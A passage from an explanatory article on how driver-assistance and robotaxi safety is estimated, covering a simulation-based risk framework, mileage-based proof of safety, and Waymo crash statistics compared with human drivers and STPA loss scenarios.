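The saving depends heavily on the channels failing independently. If a single cause made two channels fail at once in one encounter in 10,000, the chance of failure would be ten times as high, and 1,000 tests would have a 90% chance of never revealing the cause. In a realistic example from the framework, radar and lidar both have difficulty separating a stationary object from its background. Engineers can train the channels on separate data and model known shared influences, such as rain, which shortens the detection distance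 and lengthens the braking distance. But according to the framework, failures are so rare that the dependence between channels is hard to measure. An STPA analyst could look for shared causes without waiting for them to appear in tests.

The other inputs come from several sources. Customers' cars have older sensors, so their data show how often situations arise but not how well the new system handles them. A smaller development fleet and staged tests provide the performance data, and accident statistics provide the injury risks.

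Experts list the conditions that might affect each sensor and decide which variables in the Bayesian network depend on each other. Experiments are then used to check the list. In an example with computer-generated data, 100 tests that varied one condition at a time did not reveal the effect of a stopped vehicle's angle, but 96 tests covering every combination of four conditions did. The angle mattered only at high speed, and the first set of tests had varied it only at low speed.

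For each simulated encounter, the stochastic simulation draws the conditions, detection distances and control error at random, calculates any impact speed and converts it into an injury probability. In the example, 100,000 encounters gave an average of 5.6 ± 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per 100,000. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is about 1.1 such injuries per million hours, more than seven times the example's rate for human drivers in all situations combined.

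The design therefore failed, and the engineers used sensitivity analysis to find out which inputs mattered most. The car's own speed dominated the risk, while better control accuracy would have made little difference. Lowering the system's overall top speed would have made it much less useful, so the engineers instead limited how much faster the car could go than the traffic in the next lane, because congestion in that lane caused vehicles to stick out.

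The margin of 1.1 covers only the randomness of the simulation, not errors in its inputs. The estimate also leaves out software faults, which the framework controls through development rules because there is no widely accepted way to estimate how often software will fail. An estimate calculated this way would not have accounted for the missing requirement that probably destroyed the Mars Polar Lander.

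BMW accepts the system only if it causes fewer injuries than human drivers, by a chosen safety margin. The system's injury total excludes crashes that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent, so the comparison is fair only if the human total excludes such crashes too. After release, BMW monitors the cars for differences from the model and can switch the system off on particular stretches of road.

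### Proving safety by driving

A carmaker could in principle skip all this modelling and drive enough miles to measure the crash rate directly. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. A single fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 470 million miles.

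Kalra and Paddock used this kind of reasoning in *Driving to Safety* (2016). According to Zhao and colleagues, the pair concluded that the required mileage was so high that developers would need other methods, and that regulation would have to adapt as evidence arrived. At the time, no company had a driverless fleet that could cover such distances.

Waymo has since come close, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its robotaxis' crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with an estimate for human drivers on similar streets. The published reductions imply 3, 80 and 183 crashes for the outcomes below, and the intervals are calculated from those counts.

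| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | 95% interval | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.032 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 3.77 | 82% |

The differences are too large to be due to chance. Even the upper end of the interval for Waymo's serious-crash rate is about 85% below the human rate. But Waymo's rate is based on only three crashes, and Waymo leaves out possible cases until it has obtained the police report. Two more cases would raise the rate by two-thirds.

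The human crash rates are less certain than they appear in the table. Many people do not report minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also adjusts the human rates to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, supports the overall finding. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million driverless miles.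 Collision Repair Mag reports 64 Waymo crashes, which is consistent with that rate and mileage, and says the records end in December 2024. With 64 crashes, the true reduction is probably between 60% and 76%, if the human rate is correct.

The results vary widely between cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the institute found 76% fewer crashes than for human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own data show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies cover different periods and types of crash, so both San Francisco figures could be right, but neither would safely predict the result in a new city.

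Waymo's overall injury rate of 0.67 is a weighted average of its city rates, which range from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Moving more of the company's cars to Los Angeles would raise the overall rate even if the cars drove as before.

The strength of the evidence also varies by city. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, its cars had none in 67.1 million miles, which puts the true rate below about 0.045 per million miles, compared with a human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, they had none in 8.6 million miles, so the true rate could be as high as 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Human drivers in Atlanta would have had a 15% chance of no such crashes over the same distance.

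Crash counts without mileage are even easier to misread. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025. The fleet also grew, so the rise does not show that the cars became more dangerous. More than 80% of the county's Waymo crashes in 2026 caused no apparent injury.

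### Why fleet data seldom settle one loss scenario

Waymo divides its crashes by type, which is a step towards the detail that STPA needs. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 that human drivers would have had. Waymo's cars also had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with about 169 for human drivers. The improvement is therefore much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, which account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

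A crash type does not identify an unsafe control action (UCA). In a front-to-rear crash, the robotaxi may have braked too late, or it may have braked for no reason and been hit from behind. These are different UCAs with different causes. The robotaxi may also have done nothing unsafe, for example if the other driver was looking at a phone.

Crash counts also do not show whether a stationary car was right to stop. The Los Angeles Times found that 82 of the 186 Waymo crashes reported in the county in 2026 happened while the Waymo was stopped. Stopping can be the unsafe action, as it was for the robotaxis that blocked junctions during San Francisco's blackout. If a car blocks an ambulance without touching anything, the crash rates leave it out, although STPA users could count the delay as a loss.

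Dividing the crashes by cause would also leave very few in each group. If the 15 intersection crashes had five equally common causes, each would account for three crashes, and the upper limit on each cause's crash rate would be 14 times the lower limit. Many important scenarios will have caused no crashes yet.

The 271.3 million miles also span several years of software changes. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing for driverless operation in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa and had begun testing a new vehicle model. Leveson's warning that past use is a poor guide to a changed system applies here, especially to scenarios that depend on local conditions, such as snow in Denver.

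Fleet data can still rule out some estimates for a single scenario. No scenario can cause serious-injury crashes more often than all scenarios together, and the upper limit for the total rate is about one crash per 31 million miles. If a simulation predicted that late sensor data would cause one such crash every 10 million miles, Waymo's cars should have had about 27. They had three from all causes, so the prediction would be wrong for that fleet.

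A company's driving logs can also show how often a dangerous context arises, even if it almost never ends in a crash. Suppose several sensor feeds run late together once in 10,000 miles. In 271.3 million miles, that would happen about 27,000 times, enough to measure its frequency to within about 1%. Engineers could then multiply this frequency by the simulated chance that the car fails to brake in time, though that chance would be only as accurate as the simulator.
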